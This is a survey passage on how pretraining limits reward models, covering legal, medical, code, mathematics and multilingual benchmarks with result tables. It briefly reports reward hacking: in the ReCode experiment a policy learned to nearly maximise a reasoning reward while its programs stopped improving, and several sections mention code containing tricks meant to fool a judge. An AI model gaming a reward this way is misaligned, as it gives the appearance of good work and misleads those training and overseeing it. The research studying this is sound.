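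Liu, Wang and colleagues trained five reward models of different designs on the same Gemma backbone, including one with a scalar head and the Bradley-Terry loss. They tested how often each model chose a right answer over a wrong one. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all five were correct between 52.8% and 56.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a wide range of academic subjects, they scored between 64.8% and 68.8%. The similarly poor results from such different designs suggest that the backbone limited them. Its weakness could be in reasoning as much as in knowledge, however, because GPQA requires both.

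### Law

Law is a useful test case because some legal tasks depend on remembering the rules and others on reading the documents of a case. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks. Annotators with legal training wrote the marking criteria. Either rules or a language model scored the responses, and human annotators confirmed which response in each pair was better. In a check on 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed 79% of the time. The tasks fall into five groups: knowledge, understanding, analysis, decision and writing. Knowledge tasks include reciting a statute or identifying the law that applies. Analysis tasks, such as weighing evidence, usually supply the material in the prompt, and their prompts are more than five times as long as those for knowledge tasks.

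General-purpose models prompted as judges did best, led by Claude Opus 4.7 with 86.9%. The best models trained specifically for judging reached about 78%. Results for Alibaba's Qwen3 family differ clearly between the two kinds of task. All the models in this table reasoned before giving a verdict.

| Qwen3 model used as a judge | Knowledge (%) | Analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 56.2 | 50.1 |
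| 4 billion | 71.9 | 82.2 |
| 8 billion | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| 30 billion | 78.9 | 82.5 |
| 235 billion | 88.4 | 84.1 |

As the models grew from 4 to 235 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 16.5 points on knowledge but by only 1.9 on analysis. Alibaba pretrained the whole family on much the same text, so the rise in knowledge probably reflects how much of that text each model retained. A small judge can compare two readings of a contract in front of it nearly as well as a large one, but it is much worse at spotting a misquoted statute.

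The content of the pretraining text may matter too. Skywork trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on the same preference data. The Llama version scores higher on RewardBench 2's factuality questions, with 84.6 against 79.9. On the legal benchmark, the Qwen version leads by 78.1% to 70.9% overall and by 77.1% to 68.3% on knowledge. Qwen's corpus very likely contains much more Chinese text, including Chinese law. This comparison comes about as close as any existing result to showing that a reward model best judges subjects covered in its backbone's pretraining data, but it can't separate knowledge of Chinese law from command of the Chinese language.

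Huang and colleagues also tested whether training on legal preference data would help. They generated answers to exam questions and other legal queries, had GPT-5.2 grade them against reference answers, and formed about 39,000 preference pairs. They trained two reward models from Qwen3 8B, one with a scalar head and one that writes out its judgement. For comparison, they gave the untrained judge the reference answer to each test question.

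| Qwen3 8B as a judge | Knowledge (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no legal training | 76.5 | 75.7 |
| Scalar head, 39,000 legal pairs | 78.4 | 73.0 |
| Generative, 39,000 legal pairs | 74.5 | 79.0 |
| Prompted, with the reference answer | 88.4 | 82.3 |

With 306 knowledge pairs, chance can move a score by two or three points, so neither form of training clearly changed accuracy on legal knowledge. The generative model's overall gain came mainly from understanding, decision and writing. This fits earlier evidence that training on preferences teaches judgment more readily than new facts.

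However, in the same experiment on an older backbone, Qwen2.5 7B, training with a scalar head on only 6,000 legal pairs raised accuracy on knowledge from 62.6% to 76.1%. The model probably already had much of this knowledge but used it poorly when prompted as a judge. So few pairs are unlikely to have contained the specific rules that the test covers, and the researchers had removed training examples that closely resembled test items. Training brought Qwen2.5 level with the untrained Qwen3 8B, and a further 33,000 pairs did not raise its accuracy any more.

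None of these experiments added legal text to a backbone's pretraining. The closest case in the benchmark is LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised for law. Huang and colleagues conclude that it has no clear advantage, because its overall accuracy of 74.7% is slightly below Qwen3 8B's. However, it scored 83.5% on knowledge, higher than every other model of its size and several much larger ones. On writing, it scored 54.8%, compared with 70.6% for Qwen3 8B. Specialist training may therefore have added legal knowledge while making the model a worse judge of documents, but this is a guess, since LegalOne differs from the other models in more than its legal training.

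### Medicine

Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, did add text on a specialist subject, but they built a language model, not a reward model. They pretrained a very small model, with 100 million weights, on general web text, then continued pretraining it on a corpus they describe as medical. They tracked its perplexity, which converts the average log probability per token (the measure Ahrabian and colleagues used) into the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between.

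During the medical training, the model's perplexity fell from 27.3 to 13.6. A perplexity of 27 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones. Yet the finished model correctly answered only 27.9% of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and guessing would give 25%. In tests at several points during training, accuracy stayed almost flat while perplexity kept falling. The researchers conclude that a model this small learns the language of medicine without learning facts it can retrieve.

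If that holds for reward models, a backbone could become fluent in medical prose and still fail to distinguish a correct dose from a wrong one. Fluency might even make the reward model's judgments worse if it leads the model to favour answers that merely sound medical.

The experiment is weak evidence about medical text, though. To build the corpus, the researchers ranked two million passages of general web text by their similarity to three sets of medical questions and kept the top half of each ranking. Only a small part of the web is about medicine, so most of what they kept must be about something else. They also report having three million passages after removing duplicates, which is inconsistent with a pool of two million. Better medical text might have taught the model more, although a model with only 100 million weights can't hold many facts.

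A later step in the experiment bears more directly on reward models. After fine-tuning the model on exam questions, Rahman and colleagues trained it with DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers. The average gap between the log probabilities of right and wrong answers grew from 0.10 to 0.54, but accuracy on MedMCQA rose only from 33.9% to 34.9%. The preference pairs made the model much more confident but hardly more accurate, so a wide score gap doesn't show that a model knows the subject.

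A more direct test would adapt the drug-dose experiment to use less compute. Instead of pretraining new models, researchers would continue pretraining one copy of a general backbone on real medical literature.

### Giving the reward model a source

Developers can also put the missing facts in the prompt, as POLAR does with reference answers. If the reference gives a drug's dose as 5 mg, the reward model only has to identify which response agrees with it. The same rule works for every drug, so the model can learn it from preference pairs.

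When Liu, Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer to each question, its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 99.8% on GPQA and from 64.8% to 98.2% on MMLU-Pro. Across five tests of correctness, which also cover mathematics, code and instruction following, the average rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. Having the model judge each case 32 times instead, and combining the scores, raised the average only to 60.4%. The smallest gain from supplying answers was on instruction following, from 59.8% to 75.9%, probably because many different responses can satisfy an instruction and a single reference doesn't determine which ones do. These gains are the most that a reference can provide, since the researchers supplied the answer key itself. They also don't prove that the model lacked facts, because an answer key makes up for poor reasoning just as well.

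On legal knowledge questions, references helped weaker judges most. Qwen3 14B rose from 76.6% to 90.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 91.8% to 94.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 15 points to four. The effect was mixed on writing tasks, where two of the five models that Huang and colleagues tested with and without references did worse with them. A good indictment can take many forms, so a judge that marks down every departure from the reference will reject some good ones.

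Most prompts have no reference answer, so developers who want a source must retrieve documents, for instance with a search engine. These documents can mislead a reward model even when everything in them is true. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. A retrieved document states that the novel was published in 1949, and a response states that Orwell wrote it in 1949. The response seems to match the document, but he wrote the book in 1948.

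Their reward model therefore makes two judgements about every sentence of a response. It first decides whether the documents support the sentence. It then reasons about whether the sentence is actually true, using what the backbone has stored as well as the documents. The researchers trained it on queries from a Chinese search engine, with human labels for both judgements. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded it for getting each one right:

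reward = c + 0.5 f

Here c scores the judgement of truth and f scores the judgement of support. The researchers also added a bonus for catching false sentences, because most sentences in the data were true and the model otherwise got worse at finding the false ones.

The study used the F1 score, which combines the share of false sentences that the model catches with the share of flagged sentences that are actually false. A model that catches a third of the false sentences, and is right about a third of the sentences it flags, has an F1 of 0.33. The finished model scored 0.345, compared with 0.319 for one trained only to label each sentence true or false and 0.256 for one trained on a single score per response. The study didn't test the model without documents, so it can't show how much they helped. But it shows that even with relevant documents in the prompt, a reward model can miss many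 false claims or wrongly flag many true ones. A reward model with retrieval also still needs a backbone with broad knowledge, because it has to recognise when a document is outdated, mistaken or about something slightly different.

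## Code and mathematics

In code and mathematics, a reward model can work out much of what it needs to know, because a programming language has a limited set of rules that apply to every program, and the rules of algebra apply to every equation. Judging real programs still takes a lot of specific knowledge, probably more than judging mathematics does.

### What a judge of programs and derivations needs to know

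Most reward models read a program without running it. Syntax errors are probably the easiest problems for them to detect, because nearly all the code in a pretraining corpus follows the rules of its language. Tracing execution is harder, because the model has to follow the values of variables through loops and branches, and only a generative reward model can write those values out as it goes. The model also has to know how libraries behave, since most programs call code that isn't in the response.

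The following Python function should replace the word "password" wherever it appears in a text, with or without capital letters:

```python
import re

def redact(text):
    return re.sub("password", "[hidden]", text, re.IGNORECASE)
```

The function has a bug, although its syntax is valid, it runs, and it looks correct. The fourth argument of `re.sub` is the maximum number of replacements, not a place for options. Python stores `re.IGNORECASE` as the number 2, so the function replaces at most two occurrences and leaves "Password" untouched. The correct call ends with `flags=re.IGNORECASE`. Careful reasoning won't reveal the bug to a reader who doesn't know the order of the arguments. A backbone can learn that order from documentation, bug reports and forum answers, which are plentiful for a module that comes with Python. The pretraining corpus may contain almost nothing about a library with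 a few hundred users.

Judging a derivation means checking that each step follows from earlier ones. Suppose a prompt asks for the solutions of √(x + 3) = x − 3. A response squares both sides, rearranges the result to x² − 7x + 6 = 0, factorises it as (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0, and gives the answers 1 and 6. The algebra is correct, but squaring can introduce false solutions, and the prompt and response contain everything needed to find the one here. At x = 1 the left side of the original equation is 2 and the right side is −2, so the only solution is 6.

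Advanced mathematics requires more stored knowledge, such as the conditions under which a theorem holds, but textbooks repeat the same theorems, which don't change. Software libraries are far more numerous, and a new version can change how a function behaves.

### Beyond functional correctness

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tests more than 50 reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. The pairs cover five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. Some come from existing datasets, such as contest solutions before and after a bug fix. Others come from changes to public GitHub projects, with the new version of a file as the chosen response and the old version as the rejected one. The paper keeps one of these changes only if it affected a single file, the project accepted it, and several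 language models agreed that it had one clear purpose. A language model then wrote a prompt that either version could plausibly answer.

The table gives accuracy on each criterion. Skywork and Themis are reward models built on the same backbone, Qwen3 8B.

| Criterion | Pairs | Best existing model (%) | Skywork 8B (%) | Themis 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,778 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 91.8 |
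| Speed | 1,309 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 83.7 |
| Memory use | 289 | 77.2 | 71.6 | 92.0 |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 86.1 |
| Security | 991 | 78.3 | 75.0 | 93.3 |

Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for anything but correctness. This is fair for speed, where no model exceeded 67.1% accuracy, and for many of the weaker models, which were close to guessing on several criteria. But the best models were right about three times in four on the other criteria, so the description is too harsh for them.

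Correctness scores also depend heavily on where the bugs come from. Skywork's 8B model was right on 98.9% of pairs in which people had deliberately inserted a bug into a short, self-contained solution, but on only 77.5% of the bug fixes from GitHub. Project code relies more on libraries and conventions from elsewhere in the project, so missing knowledge could explain part of the drop. Noise could also explain some of it, since language models vetted the GitHub labels and wrote the prompts afterwards.

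To improve on these results, the researchers assembled more than 350,000 preference pairs covering the same criteria and languages. About 127,000 came from GitHub changes, all older than those in the benchmark and from different projects. The rest came from sources such as contest archives, code-search data, and programs into which language models had inserted bugs or security flaws. The researchers trained six reward models with Qwen3 backbones, first on 110,000 mostly general pairs and then on the code pairs. Most of the code examples included an instruction specifying which criterion to apply.

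Skywork had also trained reward models on several sizes of Qwen3 using general preference data, so we can compare the effect of a larger backbone with that of different preferences.

| Qwen3 backbone (weights) | Correctness, Skywork | Correctness, Themis | Speed, Skywork | Speed, Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 78.5 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 80.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 82.4 | 82.8 | 64.2 | 81.9 |
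| 4 billion | 86.4 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 83.7 |
| 8 billion | 87.3 | 91.8 | 64.6 | 83.7 |
| 14 billion | – | 92.7 | – | 86.1 |
| 32 billion | – | 94.3 | – | 85.0 |

On correctness, moving from the smallest backbone to the 8-billion-parameter one added 9 points with Skywork's preferences and 15 with the Themis pairs, while changing the preference data at 8 billion parameters added less than 5. On speed, the larger backbone added only 2 to 4 points, while changing the preference data added 19. Even the smallest Qwen3 model evidently represents some difference between fast and slow code, but general preference data doesn't teach a reward model to use it.

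An ablation supports this. Paul and colleagues trained the same 8B backbone on correctness pairs alone and, separately, on speed pairs alone. The model trained on correctness scored 90.3% on correctness but only 58.8% on speed, while the model trained on speed scored 82.7% on speed.

Some of the Themis models' lead may come from cues shared by the training and test pairs. Many of the speed pairs in both sets come from the same archive of contest solutions, and the GitHub pairs always favour the later version of a file. A reward model could learn to recognise revised code without detecting what makes it better. The benchmark also includes 128 maintainability pairs from a separate dataset, whose makers confirmed the improvements with a code-analysis tool. On these pairs, Themis 8B fell from 88.4% to 60.9%, and the 32B model did no better. Skywork's 8B model scored 54.7%.

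Backbone size made the largest difference when the programs contained tricks intended to fool a judge. On Python pairs of this kind, the Themis models scored 53% with the smallest backbone, 75% with 8 billion parameters and 83% with 32 billion. A small backbone may therefore be good enough to score code without such tricks but too easily fooled to score the output of a policy in training.

### From one programming language to another

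Most reward models in the study scored similarly across the eight languages. Skywork's 8B model ranged from 77.5% on C++ to 84.7% on C, but these scores are weak evidence of how well it knows either language, because speed pairs make up about a third of the C++ questions and only 1% of the C questions.

Paul and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training the 8B model on 50,000 pairs from different sets of languages.

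| Languages in the training pairs | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ | C# | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python only | 86.0 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 69.8 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
| Java only | 81.4 | 82.1 | 87.9 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| All eight | 85.2 | 83.6 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 88.0 |

Training on Python carried over well to JavaScript, which like Python doesn't require programmers to declare variable types. It carried over much less well to Java, C++ and C#, which usually do. Training on Java gave better results on those three. A model trained on the same number of pairs spread over all eight languages came within a point of the Python-only model on Python and of the Java-only model on Java, and it scored 14 points higher than the Python-only model on C++. Qwen3 must already have contained enough information about C++ to support these judgements, since a modest number of C++ examples was enough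 for the reward model to use it.

Paul and colleagues suggest that this works because pretraining data includes so much code in many languages. The benchmark can't show what happens without that data, because all eight of its languages are common in public code. A rarely used language would be a better test of thin coverage.

### Reward models built on code backbones

Some developers start from a backbone that has had extra training on code. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5 on several trillion more tokens, most of them code. In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the 7B Instruct version as the backbone for a reward model, AceCodeRM-7B. They had the backbone write 16 programs per Python problem, ran the programs on automatically generated tests, and formed about 300,000 preference pairs from the results. In each pair, the chosen program had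 to pass more than 80% of the tests, and its pass rate had to be at least 40 percentage points higher than the rejected program's.

They then used the reward model to pick the best of 64 programs from three policies. The table gives average results over several coding benchmarks. The last column shows how much of the maximum possible improvement the reward model achieved. Reaching the maximum would require picking a correct program whenever there was one.

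| Policy | Single answer | Picked by AceCodeRM-7B | Best possible pick | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.8 | 38.6 | 60.3 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40.9 | 49.3 | 72.3 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | 55.2 | 57.8 | 78.9 | 11% |

The reward model helped least with programs by its own backbone. As with natural factual errors, it may miss a mistake because its backbone would make the same one. But a better coding model may also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find hard to spot. A larger reward model, AceCodeRM-32B, achieved 48%, 28% and 17%, so it also did worst on Qwen2.5-Coder's programs.

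Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, built reward models on the purely pretrained 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. These reward models score the reasoning that comes before a program instead of the program itself. For each coding problem, a larger model wrote a line of reasoning, an improved version of it, and a version with a subtle flaw, such as a false statement or a missing step. The reward models learned to rank the three.

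On RewardBench, this training raised the 7B model's accuracy from 43.9% to 88.6% on code and from 65.8% to 99.8% on mathematics, although the preference pairs were all about code. The mathematics score is probably inflated, because the right solutions in that part of RewardBench are human reference answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the model may be able to tell them apart by style. On a new set of 219 pairs that test the quality of reasoning about code, the 7B model scored 62.6% and an earlier Skywork reward model, built on the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B, scored 61.6%, which is effectively a tie with so few pairs.

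### A general reward model with extra code training

*CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from Skywork's 8B reward model, a version of Qwen3 8B already trained on millions of general preference pairs. It trained this model further on about 53,000 pairs of programs, in which the chosen program passed every test and the rejected one failed at least one. It also added mismatched pairs, in which the rejected program solved a different problem.

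On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.9% on code, from 80.6% to 83.0% on chat and from 75.0% to 79.9% on mathematics, while safety stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to judge code improves a reward model's judgement in general. Other tests provide less support for this conclusion. When Paul and colleagues evaluated both models, CodeScaler scored 76.5 on RewardBench 2 and 87.4% on functional correctness in code, while Skywork scored 76.9 and 87.3%.

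The reward models differed clearly, though, when they were used to train a policy. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 25.0 on four coding benchmarks before training. It reached 29.3 with Skywork's scores as the reward, 33.2 with AceCodeRM-7B's, 38.6 with CodeScaler's, and 37.0 with test results. CodeScaler's training procedure also gave zero reward to programs that don't parse, and that step alone would have raised Skywork's result to about 32. Most of the remaining difference must come from the code pairs. They also made the scores less vulnerable to tricks. On Python pairs that contained tricks, CodeScaler was right 75% of the time and Skywork 58%. A reward model can therefore become much better at guiding a policy without becoming better at ranking ordinary pairs.

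### Does a code backbone help?

None of these four studies trains a general backbone and a code backbone of the same size on the same preference pairs. The next table lists Paul and colleagues' measurements for reward models with seven or eight billion parameters. The last row is a reward model that Malik and colleagues built for RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Starting point | Preference data | Correctness (%) | All five criteria (%) |
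|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis 8B | Qwen3 8B | General, then code | 91.8 | 89.8 |
| CodeScaler 8B | Skywork 8B | Code | 87.4 | 79.1 |
| Skywork 8B | Qwen3 8B | General | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | Python code | 82.5 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | Llama 3.1 8B | General | 82.6 | 75.8 |

The best reward models here all started from Qwen3, so a code backbone is not necessary for good performance. It is not sufficient either. AceCodeRM-7B had a code backbone and 300,000 code pairs, but it only matched a reward model that had neither on functional correctness, and it did worse overall. The 32B version did worse still, with 73.7% on correctness, so something in the training recipe may be limiting both models.

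This comparison does not show that code in the pretraining corpus is unimportant. Qwen3 is a general backbone, but Alibaba also trained it on a great deal of code, so the comparison is between backbones trained on a lot of code and backbones trained on even more. Qwen3 is also a generation newer than Qwen2.5-Coder. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B would make a much better pair, since they share an architecture and the second is the first with extra training. Training both on the Themis pairs would show what the additional text contributes, especially on the GitHub bug fixes, where knowledge of libraries should matter most.

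### Mathematics backbones

Alibaba also continued pretraining Qwen2.5 on mathematical text to produce Qwen2.5-Math, then built a 72-billion-parameter reward model on it. Nvidia's AceMath reward models derive from Qwen2.5-Math too. Paul and colleagues studied the Alibaba and Nvidia models along with WorldPM, a reward model that Wang, Lin and colleagues pretrained on forum votes. WorldPM is built on the general Qwen2.5 72B, so all three are the same size and come from the same family.

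| Reward model (72 billion weights) | Inserted bugs | Contest solutions | GitHub bug fixes | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM | 98.4 | 79.3 | 63.5 | 55.3 |
| AceMath-RM | 99.2 | 86.3 | 58.1 | 56.2 |
| WorldPM | 98.7 | 85.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |

AceMath matched WorldPM on short, self-contained programs but was 11 points behind on bug fixes from real projects and 12 behind on security. We would expect this if mathematical training helps a model follow an algorithm but doesn't teach it how software libraries behave. The preference data could also explain the pattern, because the two mathematics models learned to tell right solutions to mathematics problems from wrong ones, and their examples contained no security flaws.

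These experiments test only code, so they don't show whether a mathematics backbone makes a better judge of mathematics. A similar experiment could test this by training Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math on identical pairs. Qwen leads Llama in mathematics on RewardBench 2, and reward pretraining on mathematical web pages produces gains. Both results suggest that the text matters, but neither isolates the effect of its subject matter.

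Training a reward model on code also seems to help with mathematics. CodeScaler gained more on mathematics than on code. Fan, Zhang and colleagues used their code-trained reward model to train a policy on mathematics problems, and the policy averaged 51.5 on three tests, compared with 48.0 when the reward came only from checking final answers. On the hardest test, the improvement was two problems out of 30. If the effect is real, the reward model has probably learned to recognise sound reasoning in general, which both subjects require and data from either can help teach.

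### Running the program or checking the proof

Developers can avoid some of these demands on the backbone by showing the reward model what a program does. For *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) set up a public website where people gave coding tasks to two anonymous language models, ran and tried out both programs, and voted for the better one. The researchers turned about 4,700 of these conversations into BigCodeReward, which tests how well automated judges agree with the human votes. Most of the language models they tested as judges became substantially more accurate when given the results of running the programs, such as a screenshot of the finished web page.

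Part of that gain comes from giving the judge the same information as the voters. Many of the tasks were websites and games, which people choose between partly on looks, and looks are hard to predict from source code even with thorough knowledge of the libraries. The result therefore shows that execution can supply information a judge would otherwise have to work out from the code, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge the judges' backbones lacked.

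In a simple case, a test can completely replace knowledge of the library. `redact("Password")` returns the word unchanged, which exposes the bug. Whoever writes the test doesn't need to know the order of the arguments in `re.sub`, only that the function should ignore case. But someone has to think of trying a capital letter, because a test that contains "password" once in lower case would pass.

Developers increasingly have language models write the tests, so the limits of pretraining also affect the tests. For AceCoder, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 18 tests per problem. A stronger model then wrote a solution to each problem, and the researchers removed every test that its solution failed. They also dropped problems that had too few tests left, and the two steps together removed about 40% of the tests. An incorrect test can survive this process if both models misunderstand the problem in the same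 way. Zhu and colleagues found that test quality matters even when tests only supply the labels for training a reward model. They trained one version of CodeScaler on programs labelled with verified contest tests and another on programs labelled with generated tests. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, policies trained with these versions scored 16.0 and 11.6 respectively.

Tests also miss much of what makes code good. They rarely reveal a security flaw or an unreadable function, and they need a program that runs by itself, which most code from large projects doesn't. Reward models can cover what tests miss, and the two work well together. In the ReCode experiments, the policy received a reward for good reasoning only if its program passed every test, and its average result was 58.5, compared with 54.9 for tests alone. When the policy received the reasoning reward regardless of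 the tests, it learned within 50 steps to get nearly the maximum reasoning reward, while its programs stopped improving.

Proof checkers do a similar job for mathematics. In a system such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Such a checker would reject the claim that x = 1 solves the equation above. A reward model that relies on the checker needs no mathematical knowledge to recognize a valid proof, but it still has to judge whether the formal theorem matches the user's question. Most prompts and answers are in ordinary language and have to be translated first. A language model doing the translation can get the question wrong and produce a valid proof of something else.

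## Languages other than English

Reward models can apply much of what they learn about one programming language to others, because pretraining corpora contain plenty of code in all the common ones. Corpora cover human languages far less evenly. Only 8% of the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's pretraining corpus were multilingual, which leaves about 1.2 trillion for all languages other than English. Most preference data is also in English, so a reward model may have to score an answer in Greek or Hindi after training on little text and no preference labels in that language.

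### The gap on a translated benchmark

In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy reward models lose outside English. They translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate and removed items that were badly translated or that depend on English spelling, vocabulary or grammar. That left 2,869 pairs in each language, with the same labels as the English originals. They added 800 pairs of translations between English and German or Chinese, which human translators had rated.

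Every model did worse on the translated pairs than on the English ones. Language models prompted as judges lost 3 points on average and 6 at most. Reward models with a scalar head, and implicit reward models, which use a language model's own probabilities, lost more than 8 points on average and up to 13.

Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about six points on chat, hard chat and safety, but by only about two on reasoning, perhaps because code and equations look much the same in every language. On chat, the seven prompted judges lost between 0.6 and 2.8 points, while two of the other three models lost more than 20. Size explains some of this difference, since several of the judges were very large, but the smaller Gemma 2 9B also lost little.

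The next table gives accuracy in six of the languages for one prompted judge and three reward models with scalar heads.

| Model | Portuguese | Indonesian | Greek | Persian | Hindi | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 83.9 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| URM (Llama 3.1 8B) | 79.4 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| BTRM (Qwen2 7B) | 75.5 | 72.2 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 60.9 | 70.3 |
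| Tülu 2.5 reward model (13B) | 75.2 | 66.8 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 57.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same in all six languages, while the Tülu model was not far above guessing in four. Average accuracy across all the models was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%).

Gureja and colleagues sorted the languages into classes by how much data exists for each and found that models were more accurate in the classes with more data. They compared class averages and didn't calculate a correlation. Models were also more accurate in languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script, and the two patterns overlap. Indonesian is a class below Hindi, yet all four models in the table did better in Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet.

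### How much of the gap remains

By 2025 the best judges had nearly closed the gap on this benchmark. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages and compared them with earlier models.

| Judge | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 72.1 | 67.3 | 4.7 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.7 | 79.5 | 0.2 |
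| R3 14B, trained on English only | 91.0 | 88.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, prompted | 89.7 | 88.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 90.3 | 89.1 | 1.3 |
| mR3 14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 1.6 |

M-Prometheus is the multilingual successor to Prometheus 2, trained on translated judging examples in six languages. It is almost as accurate in the other languages as in English, but about ten points less accurate than mR3 in both. Even without training as a reward model, Qwen3 14B has only a small gap between English and the other languages, so most of the progress since 2024 probably came from better backbones.

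But M-RewardBench is a fairly easy test of language coverage. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges of images and text, adds Bengali and Kazakh because none of M-RewardBench's languages counts as low-resource. The benchmark also has no language from sub-Saharan Africa. Results vary more on other tests. Nvidia's 49-billion-parameter multilingual reward model scored 89.0 on M-RewardBench but 76.3 on MM-Eval, which has items in 18 languages that aren't translations of one another. mR3 14B scored 86.1 on MM-Eval.

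Low-resource languages also have few preference pairs for training a reward model. *Relic* (2025) notes that nearly all open reward models learn from preferences in high-resource languages. For low-resource Indian languages, it proposes putting a few well-chosen examples in the prompt instead of retraining the model.

### What causes the gap

A reward model could do worse in Hindi because its backbone was pretrained on little Hindi, because the tokenizer breaks Hindi words into many pieces, because post-training and preference data were mostly in English, or because the test items are badly translated. Any of these would lower accuracy on M-RewardBench, but some experiments help tell them apart.

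In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on the data in each of the five languages and tested every model on RewardBench in all five. The results below use Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the backbone.

| Language of the preference pairs | English test | Spanish test | Italian test | Korean test | Chinese test |
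|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.0 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 71.6 | 70.2 |
| Spanish | 80.9 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| Italian | 79.0 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| Korean | 79.6 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| Chinese | 81.0 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 65.6 |

All five models did best on the English test, including the four trained without English preference data. The model trained on Chinese pairs scored 81.0 in English and 65.6 in Chinese. English preference data therefore can't be the main reason the models did better in English here. The remaining explanations are the backbone, including its post-training, and the quality of the test items, since only the English test uses original text.

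Bad translation lowers accuracy somewhat. When Gureja and colleagues translated their benchmark with a weaker system, scores were 1 to 3 points lower than with Google Translate. They also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to compare translated answers. The speakers agreed with the original labels 80% to 87% of the time at first, and 94% to 98% after the researchers filtered the items and discussed disagreements with the speakers.

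Reward models are weak in different languages. URM, built on Llama, scored 9 points higher in Hindi than in Hebrew, while BTRM, built on Qwen, scored 9 points lower in Hindi. Both judged the same translated items, so translation errors can't explain this 18-point difference, which must come from the models themselves.

#### Tokenizers

A tokenizer gets its vocabulary from strings that are frequent in a sample of text, so it tends to split rare words and unfamiliar scripts into many short pieces. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) notes that "building" may be a single token while "buildin'" becomes three. When the tokenizer splits a language's words this way, the model has to assemble each word from fragments and carry information over a longer sequence before the reward head reads the last token.

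Yang tested whether this splitting explains why language models solve fewer reasoning problems when the problems are written in African American English rather than standard American English. Yang gave nine models the problems one character at a time, so neither version was split into the usual word pieces. If the splitting were responsible, the accuracy gap should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

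The experiment removed the splitting only when the models were used. They had still been trained with an ordinary tokenizer, which may have made the dialect harder to learn. The two dialects also share an alphabet and most of their words, so tokenizers could matter much more for Telugu or Amharic.

Average log probability per token is also a poor measure of how well a backbone knows a language, because it depends on the tokenizer. Text in an unfamiliar language tends to have a more negative total log probability but also more tokens, so the average can stay the same. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that on M-RewardBench the average was nearly the same in every language, but the total for the same content varied by a factor of 2.6. Studies that compare languages by average likelihood can therefore miss differences in how well the backbone knows them.

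#### Pretraining text

Anugraha and colleagues provide the best evidence that pretraining matters, because they trained three 14-billion-parameter backbones on the same 100,000 examples. Besides M-RewardBench, they used INCLUDE, a set of questions about regional and cultural knowledge in 44 languages.

| Backbone | M-RewardBench, before | After | INCLUDE, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 68.5 | 87.1 | 21.8 | 60.4 |
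| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 77.2 | 85.4 | 57.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.5 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 70.6 |

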